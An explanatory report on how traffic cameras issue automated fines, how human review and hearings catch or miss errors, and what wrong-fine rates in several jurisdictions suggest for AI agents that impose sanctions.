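# Correcting and contesting automated sanctions: what traffic cameras teach about AI agents

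## How does a traffic camera fine someone, and where can a mistake be stopped?

Traffic enforcement cameras detect driving offences and record evidence without a police officer at the roadside. The oldest kinds catch drivers who speed or run red lights, while newer ones use AI to spot a phone in a driver's hand or an unfastened seatbelt. A red-light camera takes a picture when a vehicle crosses a sensor in the junction while the light is red, according to the legal publisher Nolo's *Fighting a Red Light Camera Traffic Ticket*. A speed camera measures the vehicle's speed with radar, laser or sensors in the road. Some weeks later, a letter arrives with a picture of the car and a demand for money. That demand is an automated sanction, meaning a penalty or loss that falls on a person because a machine determined that they broke a rule, with little or no human judgement in the individual case.

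New York City's speed cameras are a good example because statutes, audits and court rulings document almost every step. The state legislature authorised them in 2013 for 20 school zones, and by the end of 2023 the city ran more than 2,200 cameras across 750 zones. They led to about 5.9 million fines that year, some 16,000 a day, according to the city transport department's annual report, *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024).

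### From the radar to the letter

Suppose a car passes a school in Queens at 37 miles per hour where the limit is 25. The radar reading is over the limit by more than ten miles per hour, the legal threshold, so the camera photographs the back of the car and its number plate. Each recording of a suspected offence is called an activation (New York officials call it an event), and a large share of activations never lead to a fine.

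Nobody is watching when the camera takes a reading, so the equipment is checked beforehand. The governing statute, *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1180-B* (Public.Law), requires the camera to pass a self-test on every day of use, a trained operator to sign a log of the test, and an independent laboratory to check the calibration once a year. The record must also include at least two images, stamped with date and time, that show the same stationary object near the car. Anyone who knows the distances can use the images to work out how far the car moved and, from the timestamps, roughly how fast it was going.

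The file then goes to the vendor, the company that supplies or runs the system under contract. In New York City, the vendor is Verra. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024) describes how Verra first screens every event and discards those that meet the city's rejection criteria, such as an ambulance on a call, a blurred picture or a missing plate. There are close to 100 such categories, and in 2023 the city recorded 45 percent of all events as rejected. Someone must also match the plate, make and model to the state motor vehicle department's records, which supply the owner's name. This can expose a misread plate, for instance when the records show a pickup truck but the picture shows a small hatchback.

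A technician employed by the city reviews each case that Verra passes on. This pre-issue review is the human check between the camera's detection and the sending of the fine. The technician confirms that the vehicle in the picture was going more than ten miles per hour over the limit in a school zone, and swears a certificate saying so. In other places, the police do this review. In Portsmouth, Virginia, the contractor reviews each case first and a police officer then signs a statement on the citation, according to the city's leaflet *Automated School Zone Photo Speed Enforcement* (2023).

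The technician is the last person who can stop a mistake before a fine is sent. A false positive is a report of an offence that did not happen. A technician who spots one prevents any harm, but if the technician misses it, someone receives a wrong fine. A fine can also be wrong when the offence was real, for example when the radar correctly detects a speeding car but the letter goes to the owner of a different one. The wrong-fine share is the proportion of issued fines that should not have been sent, for any reason.

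City technicians see only the events that Verra accepted. Verra deletes rejected events after 45 days, and the Comptroller's auditors found that the city had no access to their images. Technicians therefore have a chance to catch mistakes against owners, but mistakes in an owner's favour usually go undetected. This is sensible for owners, though the auditors, who counted the lost revenue, saw it as a weakness.

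### After the letter arrives

The city must mail the notice within 14 business days if the owner lives in the state, and within 45 if not. The notice includes the place, date and time, the camera's identification number, the images, the charge, and instructions for contesting it. After that, a mistake can be corrected only if the owner contests the notice or the city finds the mistake independently.

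An owner who pays the $50 fine can no longer contest it. In *Matter of Muladzhanov v City of New York* (2026), the Appellate Division, First Department, a state appeals court, held that two drivers who had paid their fines had waived any challenge to them. If an owner ignores the letter, the law treats the silence as an admission. According to the City of New York's *NYC parking or camera tickets* page, an unanswered ticket draws a $25 penalty after 30 days, a final notice at 65 days and a court-style judgment at 75, after which interest accrues and the city may clamp or tow the car.

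The owner's remaining choice is to request a hearing, which can be done online, by post, through an app or in person. An owner who asks within 30 days avoids the late penalty and pays the fine only if the judge upholds it. This works as a stay, which suspends a sanction while the person contests it. An administrative law judge from the city's finance department first decides whether the notice makes a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if the other side doesn't answer. The judge then considers the owner's defence and may accept hearsay that an ordinary court would exclude. The City of New York's *School zone speed camera violations* page suggests several defences, including that the camera caught the wrong car, that it malfunctioned that day, or that a thief had the vehicle. An owner who loses can appeal within the department, as the New York City Department of Finance explains,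 and then go to the state courts.

The judge is the first person to hear the owner's side, because everyone earlier works from the camera's file. How many mistakes this stage can correct depends on how many people reach it. Appeal uptake, the share of sanctioned people who formally contest, was about 3 percent in New York in 2023. The reversal rate is the share of contested sanctions that end in cancellation.

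### Who pays, and why the reading stands

A photograph of a plate identifies the car's owner, so New York makes the owner liable no matter who was driving, as long as the driver had the owner's permission, which the law presumes. The law also directs the city to avoid, as far as practicable, images that identify the driver. In return, the penalty is light. It adds no points to a licence, does not appear on a driving record and cannot be used by insurers. Other places pursue the driver. Nolo notes that many American states let owners swear that they were not driving. In Britain, the speeding case is against the driver, and the software that stores the evidence also helps staff identify that person.

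Owner liability avoids the hard question of who was driving, but it can also mean that the person who ends up paying a fine has no right to contest it. In *Matter of Josey v New York City Dept. of Fin.* (2026), the Appellate Division, First Department, heard the case of a driver caught by a camera in a car he had rented from Hertz. Hertz could have transferred the liability to him. Instead it paid the fine and billed him for it, plus fees, so it had little reason to contest it. By the time he found out, the 30 days for requesting a hearing had passed. The court held that the right to a hearing belonged to Hertz, not the driver, and that the constitution's guarantee of due process did not cover a private company's bill.

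To show that the camera worked, the city can rely on the technician's certificate, which counts as prima facie evidence of the facts in it, so the city does not have to prove them again at the hearing. Josey objected that the city had offered no proof of the warning signs that the statute requires. The judges replied that the certificate alone was enough and that he had produced no evidence that he had kept to the speed limit. In the Muladzhanov case, owners argued that the daily set-up logs were deficient, but lost because they cited no authority requiring signed logs to support a fine. The court added that owners have no constitutional right to confront witnesses, because the penalty is civil. The city must still run the tests and put up the signs, but a lapse does not automatically cancel a fine.

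An owner can still rebut the certificate by showing that the camera malfunctioned, but the government holds the records that might show this. In a guide for Buffalo drivers, the legal-aid group NCLEJ (2021) advises filing a freedom-of-information request for set-up logs, proof of operator training and proof of the signs, and explains what to do if the city has not answered a few days before the hearing.

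English criminal law also presumes that computers in general were working. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the machine had been operating properly. Under the current rule, described in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts assume that the computer was right unless there is evidence to the contrary, and only then must the party relying on it prove that it was. The ministry reopened the question because of the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters using evidence from faulty accounting software. In a February 2026 House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a peer complained that the presumption still applied and in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. Reform may not cover cameras,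 because the ministry proposed to leave out of it evidence that a device merely captures, such as photographs and breathalyser readouts.

British speed cameras have a separate source of authority, type approval. A minister approves a named model, and courts can then accept records from any unit of that model without corroborating evidence. One such order, the Home Office's *The Light Beam Speed Measuring Device Approval (No.2) 2020* (2020), approves the Truvelo LaserCam 4 in a single sentence. The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) requires an independent laboratory to test one or more production units before approval, at the manufacturer's expense. An automatic speed camera must also measure speed a second time by an independent method, if possible one based on a different physical principle. The laboratory checks that method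 with at least 500 measurements, and in use the system must discard any offence where the two readings differ by more than 10 percent. After approval, the manufacturer may not change any part, including software, without permission.

New York's statute contains no comparable approval of camera models and relies on the daily self-test and annual calibration. Type approval is a stronger check on the design, but it tests only a sample. Each unit still needs its yearly calibration and has to work with the signs and other equipment on its own stretch of road. The minister Simon Lightwood told MPs in a *Written statement to Parliament* that in 2025 National Highways, which runs England's motorways, traced a fault to the way some variable speed cameras interacted with the signs. It did so after a driver challenged a speeding charge on the M5.

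### Correcting an error, contesting a decision, and changing one's driving

Error correction, contestability and recourse are easy to confuse, because each can end with a person no longer paying fines. Error correction is the broadest and covers finding and undoing wrong sanctions, whoever starts the process. A technician who throws out a blurred picture is correcting an error, and so is a city that notices a broken camera and refunds everyone. Contestability is the sanctioned person's ability to challenge a past decision and have it revoked if it was wrong. In New York it consists mainly of the hearing and the images that the owner can inspect beforehand. Recourse is what a person can change about themselves or their conduct to get a better decision next time, which for a speeding driver means slowing down. Recourse seems to work, since 74 percent of the vehicles that received any camera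 fine in New York in 2023 received no more than two.

The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contestability as an attempt to change a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by their starting assumptions. Recourse takes the decision to be valid, while contestability allows that it may be mistaken. The Queens driver shows why one cannot replace the other. Knowing that there would have been no fine at 35 miles per hour is useful to that driver next time, but it doesn't help an owner whose plate someone misread, because that owner was not there and has nothing to change.

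Evidence can help that owner. Freiesleben and colleagues list kinds of evidence that should make a decision maker reverse its decision by its own standards, and they fit cameras well. One is incorrect data about the person, such as the misread plate. Another is overlooked information that overrides the result, such as a police report that the car was stolen. A third is disagreement between equally well-supported models. The closest equivalent for a camera is a second speed reading that does not match the first.

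Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. New York requires almost no evidence for a review, since any owner can have a hearing on request. Overturning a decision takes more, because the certificate is accepted as proof unless the owner presents evidence against it.

Contesting deals with one fine at a time, but a system-wide fault is a single defect that produces many wrong sanctions of the same kind, as the English fault did. A look-back is a search of past cases for others affected by a known fault. A random audit is an independent check of sanctions drawn at random, whether or not anyone complained, so it can find faults that no driver has noticed. Both need records, but New York's law requires the city to destroy a camera's images once a case is closed or a year after the notice, whichever is later. A look-back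 that starts late may therefore have the set-up logs but no images.

### What it means to impose a sanction directly

A system imposes a sanction directly when its output takes effect as a penalty without anyone first deciding that it should in that case. A program does this if it docks someone's tax refund, but not if it only flags the return for an inspector to read.

Traffic cameras leave less to human judgment than a police officer's ticket, but more than a system with no human step. An officer with a hand-held speed gun sees the road as well as the reading, can speak to the driver, and can decide to let the matter go. British rules for such devices expect the operator to verify the evidence in every case, at the time of the offence. A camera technician also decides, but later, and knows only what the file contains about the drive. If the technician approves the fine and the owner does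 nothing, it becomes a judgment without anyone else having to decide. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, without a person approving each one. If such an agent closes accounts or stops payments, there is no technician's review, and the first human to look at the case may be whoever reads the complaint.

A human step does not make a decision simple to contest, however. Huang and Grote limit their account to fully automated decisions partly because, when a person has the final say, someone who objects must also understand how that person used the machine's output. A vehicle owner in New York has a similar problem, because they must answer a sworn certificate but have no right to question the technician who signed it.

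Traffic cameras are a useful precedent for AI agents that issue sanctions because much is known about them and little is at stake in each case. In the first nine months of 2025, New York's cameras issued nearly 65 speeding tickets for every one written by the police, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). A camera ticket is $50, while an officer's speeding ticket is $90 to $600 plus a surcharge and licence points. The rule is a posted speed limit plus a fixed margin, so people seldom dispute what it means, and there is a photograph of the moment in question. If wrong sanctions slip through even here, where checking one takes a few minutes with a picture, they will be harder to catch where the rule is vague and the evidence is a model's interpretation of someone's records.

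## How often are camera fines wrong, and what goes wrong?

Auditors have put the share of wrong camera fines at anything from under 1 percent to more than 10 percent, partly because some cameras are far worse than others and partly because auditors count different things. A fine can also be wrong even when the speed reading is right. In November 2026, Colorado cancelled about 27,000 speeding fines because of a mistake in a document that described where the roadworks were, although the cameras had measured the cars correctly.

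### The reading, the rule and the paperwork

The fault most people would expect is a false speed reading. In 2012 Baltimore issued a speeding ticket to a Mazda wagon that the camera's own video and both photographs showed standing at a red light. Broadwater and Calvert (2012), in *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*, report that the vendor, Xerox State and Local Solutions, blamed false readings on "radar effects" from high-walled trucks. Radar measures speed from the echo of its beam. A tall, flat truck can presumably bounce that beam onto another vehicle, so the camera records one vehicle's speed with another's number plate.

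Small measuring errors do little harm to drivers who keep to the limit. Maryland allows camera fines only for drivers who exceed it by at least 12 miles per hour, so a reading that is 3 miles per hour too high cannot lead to a fine for anyone driving at the limit. The radar would have to be badly wrong for such a driver to be fined, and the photographs will usually show an error that large if someone looks at them.

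In September 2026 Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported that faults in two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG: More than 2,700 speeding offences invalidated after camera defects*). The invalid fines came to hundreds of thousands of euro, and drivers had penalty points removed. A fixed camera on a busy road can reach such a total quickly. Fixed cameras in Mayo and Kilkenny were raising €40,000 and €32,000 a week (The Irish Times, 2026, *Annual revenue for GoSafe speed camera operator surges towards €30m*).

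A fine can be wrong because of an error made outside the camera. In July 2025 the Irish police cancelled more than 900 fines from a camera on the N25 road in Kilkenny because someone had entered the wrong location for it, according to The Irish Times' *Garda revokes more than 900 speed camera fines on stretch of N25* (2025). Every notice therefore gave the wrong place for the alleged speeding. The police refunded drivers who had paid and removed their penalty points without waiting for them to ask, according to South East Radio's *Speeding fines and penalty points on N25 New Ross to Waterford road*.

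A camera that measures speed correctly can also produce a wrong fine if the system applies the wrong limit. In November 2026, Colorado's transport department admitted that it had set the wrong start date for a lower limit in a construction zone on Interstate 25, and that some drivers had received tickets as a result (McBride, 2026, *Drivers ticketed due to administrative error in I-25 construction zone*). English motorway cameras had a related fault in how they worked with variable speed limit signs, and 154 of them lost their type approval the same month (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*).

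Sometimes the speed and the limit are both right, but the fine goes to the wrong owner. Software that reads number plates can confuse letters with similar-looking digits, and *This One Change Made Colorado Plates A Problem For Traffic Cameras* (Richman, 2026) describes how this has led to false fines in Colorado. New York checks the car's make and model against registration records, but this would miss the error if the misread plate number belonged to a similar car.

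The amount of a fine can be wrong too. On 21 July 2026 Verra, which also runs New York's cameras, updated the software it uses for the Colorado Springs police, according to *Colorado Springs police issue refunds after speed camera software error doubles fines* (Sinton, 2026). *Over 2,000 Colorado Springs speeders accidentally double-charged due to software update* (Blyn, 2026) reports that the update changed Verra's internal location codes, and that more than 2,000 citations went out wrongly. The drivers had been speeding, but their fines were double the correct amount. The police use two camera vans, which move between school zones, construction zones and other places. Many American states double fines in school and construction zones, so a code that put a van in the wrong kind of zone would explain the error. The police announced the error in mid-September, eight weeks after the update.

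Kersey, a small Colorado town, charged $340 for the worst speeding although its own ordinance capped camera fines at $40, according to KYGO's *Kersey, Colorado, issues $586,000 in refunds for speeding tickets* (2026). In January 2026 the town voted to refund more than $586,000, equal to roughly 1,700 fines at $340 each.

Finally, a fine can lack legal authority. Police in South Australia withdrew 8,000 fines worth 4.7 million Australian dollars in November 2026 because mobile cameras across the state had a "non-compliance issue", according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). A non-compliant camera may still measure speed accurately, so the withdrawal does not show that the drivers had kept to the limit.

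The big Colorado cancellation, in a roadworks zone on Interstate 25 in Pueblo, was entirely due to a paperwork error. The warning period there ended on 30 July 2026, after which the state charged $75 for driving ten or more miles per hour over the limit, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Location of Speed Enforcement Cameras*. The work moved along the highway and the cameras moved with it, but nobody updated the legal description of the zone. The Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily's *科羅拉多州普韋布洛文書作業出錯 州政府須退還110萬美元超速罰單* (2026) reports that the locations on the tickets no longer matched the official file, which made all of them void. The Greek radio station Focus FM's *Φιάσκο με τις κάμερες* (2026) reports that the warning signs were up and the cameras were recording normally. The state owes more than $1.1 million in refunds, which at $75 each means people had already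 paid nearly 15,000 of the tickets.

Hudson, another Colorado town, voided $1.2 million in tickets in May 2026 after drivers protested about a camera 400 feet from the point where the limit drops from 55 to 40 miles per hour. That stretch had only one 40 mph sign. The town had also skipped the 30-day warning period, reasoning that it had held one a year and a half earlier for a camera across the road, according to KYGO's *City of Hudson voids 1.2 Million in speed camera tickets* (2026).

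| What was wrong | Case | Had the driver broken the limit? | Where the mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed reading | Baltimore | Often not | In the timed photographs |
| The limit | Interstate 25, wrong start date | Not the limit in force | In the order that set the limit |
| The owner | Colorado plates | Someone else had | In the photograph of the plate |
| The location on the notice | N25, Ireland | Probably | On the notice, to someone who knows the road |
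| The amount | Colorado Springs, Kersey | Yes | In the schedule of fines |
| The authority to fine | South Australia, Pueblo | Probably | In approval and zone files |

People can reasonably disagree about whether a speeding driver in Pueblo was wrongly fined. The driver passed a building site too fast, despite signs that gave fair warning, and escaped the fine because of a clerk's omission. But drivers can only check whether a fine is lawful by holding the state to its own documents, and the state would not excuse a driver whose paperwork was out of date. All 27,000 fines were wrong by the legal standard, but perhaps hardly any were wrong judged by the photographs. An auditor who checks the photographs one at a time will never find this kind of fault, because each one does show a speeding car.

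### What an error rate is a share of

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, the error rate depends on whether it is a share of the cars that weren't speeding or a share of the fines. Suppose a million cars pass a camera and 1 percent of them, 10,000, are speeding. The camera correctly flags 95 percent of the speeding cars, or 9,500, and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 990,000, or 990. If every flagged car is fined, 990 of the 10,490 fines are wrong, or about 9 percent.

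A vendor could truthfully tell the city council that the camera wrongly flags one law-abiding driver in a thousand, while a motorists' group says, also truthfully, that about one fine in eleven is wrong. Both figures are based on the same 990 mistakes, but the vendor divides them by the number of drivers who were not speeding, and the motorists' group divides them by the number who were fined. The vendor's figure helps someone decide whether to worry about driving past the camera. Someone who has been fined, or a judge deciding how far to trust the fine, needs the motorists' group's figure, the wrong-fine share.

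The wrong-fine share also depends on how many people speed, which has nothing to do with the quality of the camera. If *s* is the share of cars that are speeding, *d* the share of those that the camera catches, and *f* the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

wrong-fine share = *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + *ds*].

With the same camera (*d* = 95 percent, *f* = 0.1 percent) and a million cars, changing only the amount of speeding gives:

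| Cars speeding | Right fines | Wrong fines | Wrong-fine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 47,500 | 950 | 2 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,500 | 990 | 9 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 1,900 | 998 | 34 percent |

As drivers slow down, a speed camera issues fewer correct fines but about as many wrong ones, because nearly all drivers are within the limit and could be wrongly flagged. The share of fines that are wrong therefore tends to rise, even if the camera works as well as it did on its first day, so an error rate from a programme's first year is a poor guide to its tenth. According to the New York City Comptroller, the average fixed camera site in New York produced 123 notices a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022. If one notice a day had been wrong throughout, the wrong share would have risen from under 1 percent to more than 10 percent. There is no evidence that this happened, and some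 of the fall in notices may reflect newer cameras on quieter streets.

The 9 percent also assumes that nobody checks the pictures before fines are issued. If reviewers stopped nine out of ten false activations and let every correct one through, 99 of the same camera's 9,599 fines would be wrong, or about 1 percent.

Assuming that false flags fall evenly is also a simplification. One camera may have a bad angle on a truck route while the next one is fine. The average for a whole city can then be low while some streets have a serious problem, as happened in Baltimore.

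### Baltimore's four error rates

Baltimore issued about 700,000 speed camera tickets in fiscal year 2012, at $40 each. City officials said that a quarter of 1 percent were wrong, which would be about 1,750 tickets.

Reporters at the Baltimore Sun recalculated speeds from the two time-stamped photographs that came with a ticket, using pavement markings to measure the distance. A car going 42 miles per hour covers about 31 feet in half a second, so if photographs taken half a second apart show a car ticketed at that speed moving only 18 feet, it was going about 25. The reporters found erroneous readings from seven cameras. A Xerox vice president said an average person could not work out a car's speed from the images with a tape measure, but city officials said they had recently adopted a similar method for suspicious tickets.

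In December 2012 Xerox told a mayoral task force that its own review had found an error rate of 5.2 percent for five cameras, which it had switched off, and below half of 1 percent for the rest. The five cameras had produced at least 15,000 tickets, so that rate would imply at least 780 wrong tickets, but the city's transport director said the city would void or refund about 350 based on the review. Either Xerox had examined only some of the tickets, or its rate included mistakes that someone had caught before the tickets went out. Xerox also recommended switching two other cameras back on, including one of the seven where the Sun had found errors.

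The 5.2 percent figure was almost certainly a share of tickets, but Broadwater and Calvert open by writing that the cameras had wrongly ticketed about one in 20 passing cars and trucks. If so, with 15,000 tickets issued, fewer than 300,000 vehicles would have passed the five cameras combined, an average of under 60,000 each. A busy city street carries that many in a week or two. As a share of traffic, the error rate at those cameras would have been many times smaller than 5.2 percent.

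Meanwhile, the transport director had said he would hire an engineering firm to study the cameras. The consultant URS Corp. evaluated the system as Xerox had run it in 2012, and the city received the findings in April 2013. According to Techdirt's *Secret Audit Of Baltimore's Speed Cams*, URS found that more than 10 percent of tickets were wrong, 40 times the rate the city had claimed, and that another 26 percent were questionable. If 10 percent of the year's 700,000 tickets were wrong, that was 70,000 wrongful tickets, worth $2.8 million.

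The 70,000 figure is an extrapolation that assumes the tickets URS examined were typical of the whole year. Neither Techdirt nor Reason's *Baltimore Secret Audit Found Speed Camera Error Rate 40 Times Higher* explains how URS drew its sample. If a few cameras cause many of the errors, a sample that included too many tickets from those cameras would make the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the questionable tickets may have been wrong. The audit is good evidence that the city's figure was far too low, but weaker evidence for any particular number.

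The city kept the findings secret for months while council members called for their release, and the council learned the error rate only after the Sun obtained a copy. The city's chief lawyer, George Nilson, said that releasing the audit would violate a settlement with Xerox and create "obvious risks and potential exposure for the city". In that settlement, the city had agreed to pay Xerox $2.3 million for its invoices from late 2012 and to keep confidential any documents reflecting either side's internal analyses of the issues under discussion. People who might have claimed refunds therefore had no way to learn that an engineering firm had found so many tickets wrong.

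Baltimore's silence about the audit also affected people elsewhere. In August 2013, four months after Baltimore received it, a city panel in Chicago chose Xerox to take over Chicago's traffic cameras. Xerox was then saying that the problems in Baltimore accounted for less than 1 percent of the tickets there. The Chicago mayor's office later defended its checks on Xerox by pointing out that no Baltimore official had declared the company ineligible for city contracts.

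In December 2018, when a different vendor, American Traffic Solutions (now Verra), was running the cameras, Baltimore's own auditor published another figure. TheNewspaper's *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets* (2018) reports it as at least 2.9 percent, or 24,237 errors in ten months. The city gave the auditor the number of complaints to its speed camera ombudsman and the number of tickets that city staff had rejected, and nobody recalculated speeds from photographs this time.

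Adding these together does not give the share of fines that were wrong. Tickets that staff rejected before mailing harmed nobody, so including them makes the figure too high. Complaints come only from people who noticed a mistake and reported it, so relying on them makes the figure too low. If 24,237 is 2.9 percent of the total, the total was about 836,000. But the speed cameras took in $7.1 million over those ten months, which is about 178,000 tickets at $40. Unless most people didn't pay, the 2.9 percent is probably a share of everything the vendor submitted for review.

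Maryland law defines an error more narrowly than either audit did, as a violation that the contractor submits and that is "apparently inaccurate based on a technical variable" under the contractor's control. A false radar reading would count, but a fine in a zone that the city had marked out wrongly presumably would not. The auditor criticised officials for not tracking errors by this definition, because without those records they could not tell whether the contractor owed the city damages. So the 2018 figure does not show that Baltimore's cameras had become three times better since 2012.

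### Two audits that found few wrong fines

In July 2014 the Chicago Tribune reported sudden spikes in tickets from particular red-light cameras. The city's transportation commissioner ordered a review to restore motorists' confidence. The accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 126 of 15,885 tickets (0.8 percent) were invalid (Sudo, 2014, *Audit Upholds Majority Of Red-Light Camera Tickets*), and the city refunded those drivers.

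Reviewers checked whether the evidence clearly showed a violation, and a city spokesman said they gave motorists the benefit of the doubt. Under 1 percent of tickets failed this strict test, which is fairly reassuring about what it covers. The test suits red lights, where a photograph can settle most of the question by showing the car, the line and the signal. It is less informative about the spikes in tickets that prompted the review. A yellow light that is too short would produce a burst of tickets with good photographs, and an administrative judge said he had seen evidence of short yellows at camera junctions.

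The New York City Comptroller's auditors concluded in 2024 that the city issued its speeding notices accurately and kept its cameras in working order. They reviewed the latest calibration certificates for 50 randomly chosen cameras and checked that 100 others were where the city said they were. Their description of their methods does not mention recalculating speeds from the images for a sample of notices. Their conclusion about accuracy therefore rests mainly on the procedures being sound, and they give no percentage of wrong fines to compare with Baltimore's.

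The auditors did report an error rate of 11.7 percent, but for rejected events rather than issued fines. They drew 195 events at random from the 424,528 that Verra had rejected between 15 November and 31 December 2022, and found problems with 23 of them. Verra had wrongly rejected 12. In one case it took a postal vehicle for an ambulance or fire engine, and in five it excused garbage trucks under a rule meant for bus lanes. It had rejected the other 11 because the owner's details supposedly came back from the state too late, but could not produce records to prove it. Nobody received a fine in any of the 23 cases. The two-page summary, the New York City Comptroller's *Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024), refers to "errors in almost 12% of sampled events", which readers could easily take to mean that 12 percent of fines were wrong. The auditors also cautioned that their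 sample results could not be projected to all rejected events.

The figures for individual cameras are more worrying. In December 2022, one camera in Brooklyn recorded 1,031 events, and 950 of them (92 percent) were rejected. Another in Queens recorded 702 events but produced only 13 notices, a rejection rate of 98 percent. Most of these rejections were categorized as "No Vehicle Present". The radar may have reported speeding cars that did not exist, in which case the review was right to reject the events. Or the cars may have been there, and Verra discarded good evidence against them.

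Both were probably happening. Verra admitted that it had applied the category wrongly, and a vehicle was present in 4 of the 10 such rejections that the auditors sampled. In the other 6, as far as the auditors could tell, the camera had recorded a speeding event without a car. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate. A reading with no car cannot lead to a fine, because there is no plate. On a busier road, though, the same false reading could be attributed to whichever car was in the picture.

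Comparing rejection rates across cameras takes little effort, and a rate of 98 percent is a good reason to inspect the device. But the transport department told the auditors that it planned to install all 2,220 cameras before reassessing their locations. It has since agreed to review the data regularly and to deal with underperforming cameras as it finds them. Such a comparison might also have identified Baltimore's worst cameras before a newspaper had to measure the pavement to check them.

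## Does a human check before the fine is sent catch the machine's mistakes?

Camera authorities answer most complaints about wrong fines by pointing to human review before a fine is sent. This review stops many mistakes. In Queensland, where AI cameras detect phone use and unfastened seatbelts, reviewers reject about 96 percent of the cases the software passes to them. But the number of rejections is little help in estimating how many mistakes get past reviewers and go out as fines.

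### Baltimore's stationary car

The Baltimore ticket for a car standing at a red light got past three human checks. In April 2012, the camera recorded the car, which belonged to a lawyer named Daniel Doty, at 38 miles per hour in a 25 zone. The vendor, Xerox, said each potential citation went through two layers of review before a police officer had to approve it, according to a Baltimore Sun story that Spectre, a member of a car forum, reposted.

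The officer had enough evidence to spot the mistake. The car's brake lights were on in both photographs, and traffic crossed in front of it in the three-second video. The citation still carried the officer's printed signature and a statement, sworn or affirmed, that the car had been going at least 12 miles per hour over the limit "based on inspection of the recorded images".

The police department said a single officer could review up to 1,200 citations in a day, a figure Texas Public Radio also reported. Over an eight-hour shift with no breaks, that allows 24 seconds for each citation. In that time an officer can watch a three-second video, read the plate and approve the form, but not do much more. At that pace, two or three officers could have approved all of the roughly 700,000 tickets Baltimore issued in a year.

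Lack of time may not fully explain the mistake. Xerox said its two layers of review weeded out deficiencies, such as an illegible number plate. Reviewers who check every plate perfectly can still approve a false speed if they assume the radar was right. City officials did not explain the ticket, so it is unclear whether the officer looked at the video.

The city dismissed the citation at the court hearing in December. Doty said the court declined to view the video, according to WTOP's *Baltimore speed cam cites a stopped car* (2012). The judge also refused to award him costs, according to the ABA Journal's *City Dismisses $40 Speeding Ticket re Litigator's Motionless Car*. Xerox said it had added another manual review at all of its Baltimore cameras. An extra reviewer would help only by checking something the others had ignored, such as whether the car was moving.

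A high approval rate does not show that review is working either. In Montgomery County, also in Maryland, 94 percent of speed camera events became citations in fiscal year 2019, which a county report took as a sign of accurate cameras. Careless reviewers who approved a bad camera's mistakes could produce the same figure.

### How an AI camera picks out a driver

Detecting a phone or an unworn seatbelt requires interpreting a picture, whereas a speed camera takes a measurement. In Victoria, each camera trailer has two cameras and an infrared flash, according to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*. One picture shows the front seats through the windscreen, and another shows them from above, which can reveal a phone on the driver's lap. Software examines the pictures, deletes those without a likely offence and flags the rest for people to check.

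The software is a machine-learning model, trained on examples rather than written rules. Such models typically score how likely each picture is to show an offence, and the operator chooses the threshold score above which the software flags a picture. A low threshold catches more offenders but also flags more wallets and dark shirts. An authority with enough people to check the flags can set it low.

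Human checks seem to have caught the machine's mistakes in Queensland. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024. The software makes separate assessments for phones and seatbelts, so one photograph can count twice.

| Stage | Who decides | Cases examined | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The vendor's AI model | 208.4 million | 2.7 million (1.3 percent) |
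| First human check | The vendor's reviewers | 2.7 million | 137,000 (5 percent) |
| Second human check | Two people at the state revenue office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines (83 percent) |

The vendor, Acusensus, has supplied the state's cameras since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Its reviewers discard 19 of every 20 flags. Some of those may show real offences in pictures too unclear to support a fine, so the software is not necessarily wrong 95 percent of the time. But the reviewers are plainly not rubber-stamping the flags. If they spent ten seconds on each one, the year's flags would take 7,500 hours, the annual work of four or five full-time staff.

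The revenue office's reviewers see cases after most of the bad ones have been removed, and five in six of those they see end in a fine. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, is probably a greater danger here than at the vendor. A reviewer who keeps approving cases may stop looking closely, whereas one who has rejected 19 in a row expects the next to be wrong too. Still, the revenue office rejected about 23,000 cases in 2024, so its staff were not approving everything.

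Other places also use several checks, but differ in who employs the reviewers. In New South Wales, the vendor's staff look first, then officers at the state transport agency, and finally the revenue office. This is according to a post on the forum OzBargain that appears to reproduce the agency's description. The vendor's staff see cropped and pixelated pictures, which protects drivers' privacy but removes some context. In Victoria, "qualified independent officers" check the flagged cases before the police decide whether to fine.

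Western Australia's official accounts differ on the number of human checks. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, at least two independent people review each flag, but another WA Government page, about the warning period before fines began, gives the number of reviews as three. The Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* mentions the revenue officer's check but omits the check by the vendor's reviewer, who handles about 20 times as many cases as the officer.

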